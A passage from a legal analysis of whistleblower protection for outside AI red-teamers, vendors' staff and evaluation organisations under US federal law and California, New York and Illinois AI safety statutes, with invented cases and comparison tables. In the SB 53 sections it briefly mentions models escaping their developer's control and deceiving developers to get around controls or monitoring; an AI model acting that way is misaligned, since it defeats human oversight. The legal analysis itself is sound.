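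Under a control test, long, full-time service makes a worker more likely to count as an employee. In the late 1980s Microsoft used freelancers, including software testers, who worked on its premises for years alongside regular staff and under the same managers. They had signed agreements calling themselves independent contractors, but the Internal Revenue Service concluded that they were employees under the common-law test, and Microsoft accepted this. In *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (1997) a federal appeals court ruled in the workers' favour over the company's stock purchase plan, and Microsoft later paid about $97 million to settle. A red-teamer who works full-time for a year, on a developer's laptop and under one of its managers, has a similar case. One who works for only three weekends would have trouble qualifying as an employee under the federal test, though she might still qualify under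 California's.

The chance that a court will classify her as an employee offers limited comfort to a tester deciding whether to report a danger, because the court may not rule until years after she has lost the work. Companies can also avoid the question by hiring testers through an agency, which puts them in a different legal position.

The California test does not help unpaid testers. The state's Labor Code also generally protects people who do a substantial part of their work in California, so a freelancer who tests a San Francisco company's model from Boston may have to rely on Massachusetts law.

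Section 1102.5 protects a freelancer who does count as an employee, but only for reports of lawbreaking. It applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". This helps testers because most of what a red-teamer produces is reports made as part of ordinary work, and employers have argued under some other laws that such reports do not count as whistleblowing.

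### When the tester works for somebody else

Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation by "an employer, or any person acting on behalf of the employer". A vendor that fires a tester at the developer's request is still her employer and still liable. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that the section also covers reports of violations by someone other than the employer. An evaluation organisation in California therefore may not dismiss a researcher for telling a regulator that a developer broke the law.

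California's section 1102.5 usually does not restrain the developer itself, but it lets some vendors' staff hold the client responsible. Since 2016, its definition of "employer" has included a "client employer", a business that obtains workers from a labour contractor to do its regular work. The workers must do the job at the client's premises or worksite, the client must use more than five such workers, and salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime pay do not count. An hourly rater whom a staffing firm places in a developer's office could qualify, but a salaried biologist at an evaluation organisation would not, even if she worked inside the developer for four months, as Apollo's staff are to do at OpenAI.

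A vendor's employee could also argue that the developer jointly employs her, as the NLRB found Google did with Accenture's staff. That ruling applied federal union-organising law and would not bind a court hearing a section 1102.5 claim. The ABC test may not help her either, because in *Curry v. Equilon Enterprises* (2018) a California appeals court declined to apply it in a wage dispute to a worker who was already somebody's employee. The vendor's employee would then have to prove that the developer controlled her pay, hours or conditions, and developers can arrange their contracts to avoid such control.

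New York protects freelancers better. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has defined employees to include "natural persons employed as independent contractors" who do work that furthers the employer's business and are not themselves employers. It protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

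A freelance red-teamer in Brooklyn therefore has clearer protection than one in San Francisco, and for more kinds of report. The New York law gives much less protection to vendors' staff and researchers at evaluation organisations. Because it covers an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", a researcher who reports a developer's conduct may have no protection even against retaliation by her own organisation. California's section is broader on this point. The New York definition also excludes freelancers who employ an assistant, and it excludes organisations because they are not natural persons.

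Where no statute applies, the common law in most states still allows an employee to sue if her employer fires her for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help, a whistleblower often cannot predict whether this rule will protect her. California's courts have also limited the rule to employees. In *Sistare-Meyer v. YMCA* (1997), an appeals court held that an independent contractor could not use it to challenge the end of her contract.

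### Fraud on the government

The federal False Claims Act protects "any employee, contractor, or agent" who suffers discrimination for trying to stop fraud against the government. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. Congress added contractors and agents in 2009, when it also removed wording that had limited the remedy to acts by the worker's employer.

A freelance red-teamer could use the Act if, for example, she objected to a developer selling a model to a federal agency based on safety test results it knew were false, and the developer ended her contract in response. But her report must concern a false claim on government money, so the Act would not apply if the developer sold the same dangerous model only to private customers.

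The Act is less useful to people employed elsewhere. It still describes the harm as discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment", and courts usually look for something like an employment relationship. A researcher whose organisation tests without pay has no such relationship with the developer. The right to sue for a reward is wider, since any person or organisation can bring such a case. A successful claimant usually receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. The reward might make up for a lost contract, but only in a case about public money, and such cases can take years.

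### Nuclear power and aviation

Congress has written broader laws for industries in which outside workers handle safety. The Energy Reorganization Act protects people who report nuclear safety violations. It defines employers to include companies that hold or seek a nuclear licence and their contractors and subcontractors, so an inspector who works for a contractor at a nuclear plant has the same protection as the plant's own staff.

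The nuclear statute may also cover retaliation by the client. In the mid-1980s the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Company, to interview workers at its Watts Bar nuclear plant about safety problems. Some of the firm's employees later complained that TVA had retaliated against them through its treatment of the firm's contract. In *Hill v. TVA* (1989) the Secretary of Labor ruled that they could bring a claim against TVA although it had never directly employed them, but did not decide whether TVA had retaliated. The case is the closest parallel to an evaluation organisation's position because TVA hired the firm specifically to find safety problems.

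The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately forbids licensees and their contractors from retaliating and can fine them if they do. It can penalize a company even if no worker has won a lawsuit, and the company needs the Commission's permission to operate.

In aviation, a 2000 statute similarly protects employees of airlines and of contractors that do safety-sensitive work for them. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended it to employees of aircraft manufacturers and of their contractors and suppliers. The statute covers reports of violations of aviation safety rules. The Department of Labor's regulations define an employee to include someone "whose employment could be affected by" a covered company, which helps a contractor's employee argue that a client may not make her employer fire her for reporting.

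These statutes show that Congress can protect contractors' staff without halting an industry, but their approach only partly suits AI. A nuclear plant or an aircraft maker works under detailed federal safety rules and needs a federal licence or certificate, so a worker can often point to a rule that somebody broke. Federal law sets far fewer such requirements for AI models. A statute that copied the wording on contractors but still protected only reports of violations would leave many reports about dangerous models unprotected.

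### Sarbanes-Oxley and *Lawson v. FMR*

The most important decision on contractors' employees comes from financial law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Section 806 forbids retaliation against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be shareholder fraud, a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. She may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The ban applies to public companies and to "any officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent of such company".

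For years officials read the section narrowly. Gitau and colleagues recount that Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote it, complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010 but did not settle whether it also protected a contractor's employees.

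Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies in the Fidelity group that advised and managed mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. Lawson, a senior finance director, believed that Fidelity was overstating the cost of running the funds. Zang, a portfolio manager, raised concerns about inaccuracies in a draft filing to the securities regulator. Lawson said retaliation had forced her to resign, and Zang said Fidelity had fired him for speaking up. Both sued under section 806. Fidelity argued that the section protected only employees of public companies. The trial judge let the cases go ahead, but an appeals court ruled for Fidelity.

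In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "no contractor may discharge an employee" naturally means that a contractor may not discharge its own employee. On Fidelity's reading, the word "contractor" would have almost no effect, since contractors rarely have the power to fire their clients' staff. Ginsburg also pointed to Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had been well placed to notice the fraud, and to the mutual fund industry, where hardly anyone would be protected if contractors' staff were not. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but relied on the text alone.

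Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito. She noted that the section's headings refer to employees of publicly traded companies. She also argued that the majority's reading went much too far, because the same sentence bars retaliation by individual officers and employees of public companies. Under that reading, she argued, a babysitter could bring a federal case against a parent who worked for Walmart if the parent dismissed him after he voiced suspicions that the family's teenage son had taken part in internet fraud. The majority replied that such cases had not appeared in practice. It considered limiting the section, for example to contractors carrying out their role for the public company, but did not choose a limit because Lawson and Zang had reported fraud that directly affected the funds' shareholders.

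Lower courts soon set limits. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a marketing firm's employee reported that the firm was overbilling its client, the drug company Merck. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim, reasoning that Congress meant to stop fraud by public companies or by contractors acting for them, not to police every dispute between a contractor and its client. Other trial courts have taken a similar view. This limit should matter little to a model tester, because she would be reporting the developer's own conduct, which she learned about through her work on its model.

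The more serious limit is that *Lawson* leaves unsettled whether a public company may retaliate against its contractor's staff. The plaintiffs accused their employers, the Fidelity companies, of retaliation, and nobody accused the mutual funds. The decision therefore establishes that a contractor may not retaliate against its own staff.

A tester can argue that section 806 forbids a public company to retaliate against another organization's employees. The section bars the company from discriminating against "an employee", without adding "its own". The Department of Labor's regulations for the section, like its aviation rules, cover a person whose employment a covered company "could" affect. But a developer could answer with Ginsburg's reasoning, which rested on the idea that firing, demoting and suspending are actions an employer takes against its own workers. Since *Loper Bright* (2024),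 courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Gitau and colleagues call the concern in *Lawson* "directly analogous" to the evaluator problem. The analogy holds in that people outside a company may be the best placed to see its wrongdoing. It is weaker on the point that matters most to them, because *Lawson* restrains the evaluation organisation, while the retaliation evaluators fear comes from the developer.

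Section 806 has recently become more relevant to AI. It covers companies with publicly registered shares, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta were already public. A contractor or evaluation organisation that works for any of them may now have to treat its own staff's fraud reports as protected, though it is unsettled whether an unpaid evaluator counts as a "contractor".

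The section covers reports of fraud, however, not of danger alone. An Anthropic red-teamer who told a federal agency only that a model could help make a weapon would not qualify. She might if the company had told investors that its models could not do this, or had hidden the result when describing its safety tests to them. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot sue under the main antifraud rule for a pure omission, only for a half-truth, where the omission makes another statement misleading. A safety report that describes several biology tests but leaves out the alarming one looks more like a half-truth. The tester would still need to reasonably believe that investors would care about the omitted result. That belief is easier to justify if the model might expose the company to enormous lawsuits than if the failure is minor.

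Proving the link to her report would then be comparatively easy. Section 806 uses the contributing-factor test, and the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a whistleblower does not have to prove that her employer intended to retaliate.

### Federal contractors and the bill to expand their protection

Two further statutes currently protect employees of federal contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees, but not the contracting organisations themselves. Section 4712 of title 41 of the United States Code applies to most agencies' contractors and grantees, and section 4701 of title 10 applies to those of the Defense Department and NASA. Both cover reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so a tester who qualifies can report a dangerous model without identifying a law that was broken.

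An outside tester has to qualify through federal funding. A researcher qualifies if her organisation tests models under a contract with a federal agency, and a vendor's employee may qualify if the vendor is a subcontractor on a developer's federal contract. Selling something to the government does not make all of a developer's suppliers federal subcontractors. Most of the testing described so far rests on private agreements and would fall outside both sections.

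Neither section states whose retaliation it forbids. Each provides only that the employee "may not be discharged, demoted, or otherwise discriminated against". If a developer pressed its subcontractor to remove a tester, the tester could argue that the developer had also discriminated against her. That argument has a stronger textual basis than the equivalent one under Sarbanes-Oxley, but it requires the developer to be a federal contractor.

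Congress is now close to widening both sections. The bill is the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, and it has gone through Congress under three numbers:

- S. 874, which Senator Gary Peters introduced in March 2025, passed the Senate on 29 April 2026 without objection. In May, The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2026) listed it as held at the desk, meaning that the House had received it but had not sent it to a committee.
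- S. 4631 passed the Senate on 21 May 2026, also without objection. The text in Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) is almost identical to S. 874. Apart from the year in the title, the visible difference is that it replaces paragraph 8, and not paragraph 7, of one subsection of the defence statute. The Senate probably passed the bill again to correct a drafting slip.
- H.R. 5578, the House's own version, passed the House by voice vote on 20 July 2026.

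The House and Senate versions differ on intelligence work. Current law exempts the intelligence agencies, and both Senate bills would remove that exemption. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) states that the House bill would do the same, but the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 20 July leaves the exemption in place. The difference could matter to someone who tests a model for an intelligence agency.

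The House debated S. 4631 on 30 November. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the presiding officer judged that the ayes had won the voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the postponed vote on an amended version of the bill for 1 December.

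The outcome of that vote is unconfirmed. Passage would not have made the bill law, because the Senate would still have to accept the House's amendment. The *Floor Activity Summary* for 3 December (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) records no action on S. 4631, and the bill is not among the measures the Senate then reported having passed. The House was next due to take up legislation on 8 December. If the two chambers do not agree before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

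The bill would make four changes that matter to outside testers. First, it would replace "employee" with "protected individual", a term that includes the contractor, subcontractor or grantee itself. This would protect an evaluation organisation with a federal grant in its own name, as well as a freelancer working as a subcontractor on a federal contract. Second, it would protect anyone who refuses an order to break a law connected with the contract. Third, it would bar federal officials from asking a contractor to retaliate, which current law allows in some circumstances. Fourth, it would prevent any agreement, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration, from waiving the right to bring a claim in court.

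Peters told the Senate that the law protecting contractors' whistleblowers was weaker than the laws for federal and private-sector employees (Congressional Record, 29 April 2026). In the House debate in July, Representative Eric Burlison cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. This is evidence that legal protection affects whether people report, though it is a supporter's summary and concerns housing contractors.

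Burlison also described the public danger that a contractor might report as one "related to a contract or grant", but the bill's text contains no such condition. As written, the bill could protect an employee of an evaluation organisation with a federal grant who reported a public danger she found in unrelated private testing. A court might be reluctant to read it so broadly, since the whole statute concerns federal money. The bill would not help an evaluation organisation that takes no federal money, or prohibit a developer without federal contracts from retaliating.

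### How the six positions fare

The table shows whether each law would stop the developer itself from retaliating against a tester who works in a state where the law applies and reports something it covers to an eligible recipient.

| Position | California section 1102.5 | New York section 740 | False Claims Act | Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Federal contractor laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: freelancer | Yes, if the ABC test makes her an employee | Yes, unless she is an employer herself | Yes | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Not now; S. 4631 would cover a federal subcontractor |
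| B: vendor's employee | If the developer is a client employer or joint employer | Only if the developer jointly employs her | Doubtful | Arguable, if the developer is a public company | Arguable, if vendor and developer both work on a federal contract |
| C: employee of a paid evaluation organisation | Rarely | No | Doubtful | Arguable, if the developer is a public company | Arguable, if both organisations have federal money |
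| D: employee of an unpaid evaluation organisation | No | No | Very doubtful | Arguable but weak | Arguable, if both organisations have federal money |
| E: the organisation | No | No | Unclear | No | Not now; S. 4631 would cover a federal contractor or grantee |
| F: researcher with public access | No | No | No, though she can sue for a reward | No | No |

The biologist in the invented example is in position D. Section 1102.5 prohibits her own employer from punishing her for telling a regulator about the missing test result if she works in California and reasonably believes that it makes the developer's safety report unlawful. California's AI safety law, SB 53, makes that belief easier to justify because it bans some misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

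None of these laws clearly stops the developer from ending the access agreement in response. The developer is not her employer, and no labour contractor supplies it with staff. If it is a public company, she could argue that the omission was a fraud on shareholders and rely on the Department of Labor's broad definition of an employee, but she would be asking a court to go further than *Lawson* did. If neither the developer nor her organisation receives federal money, the contractor laws do not help her, with or without S. 4631. Her organisation, which loses the access, has no claim.

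The result would be different if the developer had hired the same biologist as a freelancer in New York. Section 740 requires a good-faith effort to warn a supervisor, and her two unanswered messages might well count as one. If so, she could have reported the danger to a public agency without showing that anyone had broken the law, and the developer could not lawfully have ended her contract for doing so.

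## How California, New York and Illinois treat outside testers in their AI safety laws

California legislators have twice written outside testers into the whistleblower section of an AI safety bill. The governor vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, and the legislature removed the testers from the second, SB 53, about a week before passing it. New York and Illinois have since passed their own AI safety laws.

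### How California's definition narrowed

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer had broken the bill's rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban on retaliation would have covered the developer and "a contractor or subcontractor of the developer", including vendors. Contractors and unpaid advisers would have counted as employees if they helped to assess or manage that risk.

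Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the most expensive models and ignored how risky a model's use was. His veto message did not mention whistleblowers. He then asked a group of experts to advise on how the state should regulate frontier models.

The experts' final report, published in June 2025, was more cautious about protecting contractors than some later accounts suggest. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) quotes it in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* as saying that broader coverage may make developers more accountable "but also imposes greater cost", since they might need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) also describes the report as noting tradeoffs. The San Francisco Public Press, a local nonprofit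 newspaper, instead reported that the panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties because this would bring "stronger accountability benefits". AIWI rejected the panel's argument about cost and complained that the panel lagged far behind the best practice elsewhere. The panel was firmer about what people should be able to report, and suggested that legislators look beyond violations of law.

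Wiener's next bill, SB 53, nevertheless began with broad coverage. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints the bill's text at the time. The draft defined an employee as "a person who performs services for an employer", including any "contractor, subcontractor, or an unpaid advisor" who was "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk". It listed freelancers, board members and workers supplied by a labour contractor as examples.

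Freelancers (position A) and many vendors' employees (B) could therefore have sued a developer for retaliation. An unpaid tester who dealt directly with the developer, as Labenz did with OpenAI, could plausibly have claimed to be an unpaid adviser.

The July draft did less for evaluation organisations. A separate clause would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence an organisation that helped them assess catastrophic risk, or its employees. Both could have reported concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. But the clause did not forbid retaliation. The biologist in the invented example could have ignored her NDA and told the Attorney General about the missing result, and the developer could still have ended the access agreement. She might also have argued that she was an "unpaid advisor", though the separate clause suggests that the drafters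 saw evaluators' staff as a different group. Ganz and Koch wrote that the legislature cut protections for evaluation organisations "at the last minute". The main protection those organisations lost was this ban on gag clauses.

The enacted law also requires less disclosure about outside testing than the July draft. The draft would have required developers to publish how much access outside testers had before a model's release, and any limits on what the testers could tell the public or officials. Under the enacted law, a large developer need only summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers may not learn about limits on what an evaluator could say.

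The California legislature rewrote the whistleblower section of SB 53 between 2 and 5 September 2025. The section now protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk ...". In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, and said that "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors, are not protected" as a result. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

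In July, the bill used the words "assessing, managing, or addressing" to describe outsiders it would protect in addition to ordinary employees. The enacted law keeps the words but uses them to restrict which employees can report a catastrophic risk.

### Why the legislature removed contractors

The public record gives only a general explanation for this change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. The newspaper requested legislative records and received letters to committees, but no communications with Wiener or his staff.

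The fullest account comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53 and that OpenAI subpoenaed that August. Gandhi said companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if the law protected too many people, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously. Gandhi was defending a compromise his group had backed, but his account fits the committee's explanation.

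The argument about trade secrets seems weak. Both the July draft and the final law protect reports only to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A contractor who gave secrets to a rival or a newspaper would have had no protection under either. The final law also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires the Attorney General to weigh the risk to trade secrets before sharing those reports. The legislature could have applied the same safeguards to contractors' reports.

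A more serious worry is misuse by contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, as the Public Press noted. A contractor who expected to lose her work could file a report to make the loss look like retaliation, but she would have needed reasonable cause to believe what she reported. The July draft also seems to have covered only contractors who worked on catastrophic risk, which would have excluded most people who label data or rate chatbots' answers.

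The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the whole whistleblower section, even after the legislature had removed contractors. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, they argued that existing law already protected people who reported illegal acts and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They cited Sarbanes-Oxley as a law that protects reports of dangers to public health, but its section 806 covers fraud. California already has a special rule for health care, which protects workers who report unsafe conditions even if nobody has broken a law. The groups made a stronger argument when they warned that researchers can disagree about what counts as a danger.

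Critics of the amendments thought the legislature had given up too much. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Ganz and Koch argued that evaluation organisations are best placed to oversee models because they lack the conflicting incentives of a company's own staff. This overstates the evaluators' independence, since they need the developer's goodwill to get access.

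LawAI thinks, in the law's favour, that limiting catastrophic-risk reports to employees who work on such risks should make the reports better informed. This provides a better argument for including outside testers. By the same reasoning, the definition should also cover a biologist who tests models for dangerous abilities, whoever pays her.

### What SB 53 protects

As enacted, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Outsiders may struggle to tell who qualifies, because companies do not always publish how much computing they use. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public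 information.

An employee's protection depends on what she reports:

- **A violation of law.** Every employee can report one, including a violation of SB 53 itself. A developer breaks SB 53 if, for example, it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A large developer also breaks it by ignoring its own published safety framework. For most employees this protection comes from section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves.
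- **A danger that breaks no law.** Only a covered employee can report this. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

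1. gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes dangers from information already public in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

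Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must update the employee monthly and tell their directors about such reports quarterly. Under the July draft, outside testers who counted as employees could have used this channel too. It might have helped someone like Labenz, who had to reach a board member on his own.

### A danger just below the threshold

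Suppose a safety engineer at a frontier developer finds that a model gives expert-level help making a chemical weapon. She is clearly a covered employee. She estimates that an attacker could release the chemical in a railway carriage, kill 20 people, seriously injure 25 and cause $300 million in damage.

SB 53 adds deaths and serious injuries together, so the tester's total is 45. Both that total and the damage are too low, and she cannot combine them to reach the threshold. The law also counts each incident separately, even if two attacks in different cities together hurt 90 people. SB 53 does not protect her from dismissal if she tells the Attorney General that the model could lead to such an attack and the developer has broken no law.

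Six additional serious injuries would bring the total to 51 and change the result. The law requires only a material risk of more than 50 casualties, so she could also report the danger if her best guess remained 45 but she had good reason to think that a crowded carriage might push the total to 60. If the developer is large and had promised in its safety framework not to release a model with this ability, she could report the broken promise as a violation, however few people were at risk.

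Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause, which is less than proof. But an engineer who asked a lawyer whether she could safely report would still have to discuss casualty estimates, and some people would probably give up at that point. LawAI also fears that people would be discouraged from reporting.

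### Where published readings of SB 53 conflict

The San Francisco Public Press and LawAI disagree about whether the law protects employees who report a danger before it causes harm. The newspaper reported that the law protects warnings only after someone has been hurt, except for predictions of a mass catastrophe. Its comparison with other laws goes further and lists reports before harm as "not protected". LawAI reads the law as protecting covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk in advance.

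The statute supports LawAI's reading, because it protects reports that the developer's activities "pose" a danger and defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk. The newspaper seems to have relied on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. But that definition determines which employees are covered and which events the developer must report to the state, not what employees may report.

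Low- and mid-level staff can report violations under the statute, as LawAI explains. The newspaper also wrote that the law excludes thousands of these employees, but that is true only of reports about danger.

LawAI's own account needs two smaller corrections. It gives a risk of 49 deaths as an example too small to report, but two serious injuries in the same incident would take the total over the threshold. It also says the law excludes any cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out. But the statute requires only that the attack happen without meaningful human oversight, so it might cover an attack in which a hacker gave the model one instruction and then left it to work alone.

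Both sources treat contractors as excluded, though LawAI adds that a court might count a long-term, full-time contractor as an employee. That argument seems stronger than LawAI suggests. The legislature put SB 53's whistleblower section in the Labor Code, where the ABC test generally applies. A freelance red-teamer who is an employee under that test would probably also be a covered employee, since her job is to assess dangerous abilities. The removal of contractors from the bill would not defeat her claim, because she would legally be an employee.

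*California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), from Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that advises employers, cites the state's "expansive definition of 'employee'" and its rules on joint employers, and suggests that developers may want to make sure their contractors and service providers also comply.

An evaluation organisation's staff could try a different argument, though it would probably fail. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against "a covered employee", but the definition doesn't specify who must employ that person. A biologist who works for an evaluation organisation and assesses the kind of risk the definition covers could therefore qualify, especially as the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. However, the act also requires developers to notify all covered employees of their rights, which makes most sense if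 they are the developer's own staff. A court that found the wording ambiguous would also look at the legislative history, where the committee's analysis plainly excludes red-teamers and auditors.

### Reports from the public, and the first official figures

Outside testers don't have to be employees to use one part of SB 53, which requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let any member of the public report a critical safety incident. This suits evaluators badly because most such incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the law excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, which is what some evaluators look for. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 also doesn't protect members of the public from retaliation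 for making these reports.

It is hard to judge how the whistleblower section has worked since it took effect in January 2026. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about covered employees' reports. The law does not require this information to include reports from outside testers, so it may show little about the gap in their protection.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers each year, but the required review does not include the definition of covered employees. In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the law. It is unconfirmed whether the legislature has since amended the whistleblower section, or whether anyone has sued under it.

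### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general law, section 740, though this was not the original plan. In September 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as protecting employees and contractors, but the committee cited an early draft.

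Governor Kathy Hochul signed a negotiated version of the bill that December. The San Francisco Public Press reports that she had first proposed replacing the bill with text almost word for word from SB 53. The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, resisted and kept stronger accountability and liability provisions than California's.

This arrangement suits freelancers because section 740 covers them and has no casualty threshold. If the safety engineer in the railway example had been a freelancer in New York, she could have reported under section 740 that 45 people were in danger. LawAI notes that New York's law can cover significant harm to a single person.

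The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will then have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under section 740, freelancers working for those developers will be able to report breaches of these duties.

Staff of vendors and evaluation organisations gain much less, because section 740 covers only the conduct of a worker's own employer. New York relied on this general law, so the law's gaps also apply to AI testing. A whistleblower section written for AI could have addressed the own-employer limit, for example by copying the ban on gag clauses from California's July draft.

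### Illinois SB 315 and its auditors

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires outside scrutiny. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

It is unconfirmed whether SB 315 protects the auditors or their staff from retaliation. If it does not, they will have to rely on the state's general law, the Illinois Whistleblower Act. That act covers reports of danger as well as violations, and its three-part test for who counts as an employee is much like California's. A freelance red-teamer could therefore have a good claim against a developer. But like New York's law, the act covers information about the practices "of the employer". An auditor's employee who reported a developer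 would be describing another company's practices, so she might have no claim even if her own firm dismissed her.

A developer that must be audited every year cannot respond to unfavorable findings by ending outside scrutiny altogether, as it can under a voluntary access agreement. If the law lets it choose its auditor, it could still hire a more lenient firm the following year, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could. An auditor replaced this way would find it hard to sue for retaliation, even with a legal right to do so.

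California also came close to requiring audits. Amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in July 2025 would have required annual audits starting in 2030. Auditors would have had to send the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing, without knowingly leaving out a material fact. The legislature removed the audit requirement before the bill passed. A reporting duty can protect an auditor in practice, since she can tell a client who wants silence that the law requires her to report. It would also ensure that the state received some information even from an auditor who did not want to be a whistleblower.

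### The invented example in each state

The developer in the invented example is based in California, but the biologist's protection will usually come from the law of the state where she works. The table applies if she reports to a suitable public agency. The Illinois column is based on the state's general whistleblower law.

| Situation | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reports a violation and her own organisation dismisses her | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
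| She reports only a danger and her own organisation dismisses her | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| The developer ends the access agreement in response | Probably lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| She is instead the developer's freelancer, reports only the danger and loses her contract | Unlawful if the ABC test makes her an employee | Unlawful if she first made any required effort to tell a supervisor | Unlawful if she counts as an employee |

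In California, she should therefore report a violation if she can. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it makes under its safety framework, along with their results. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it generally has to describe and justify the redaction. Omitting a result without any note is harder to defend. The developer might reply that the nonprofit's test was not part of its framework, but she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law.

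That protects her from her own organisation, but probably not from the developer. If she reports only the danger, she may not be protected from her own organisation either, because SB 53's rule on catastrophic risks restricts frontier developers, and her nonprofit is not one.

In New York and Illinois, an outside tester can describe a danger without identifying a violation, but this helps her only if the law treats the developer as her employer. A tester who works for a nonprofit is probably worse off there than in California.

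## What an outside tester may disclose, and to whom

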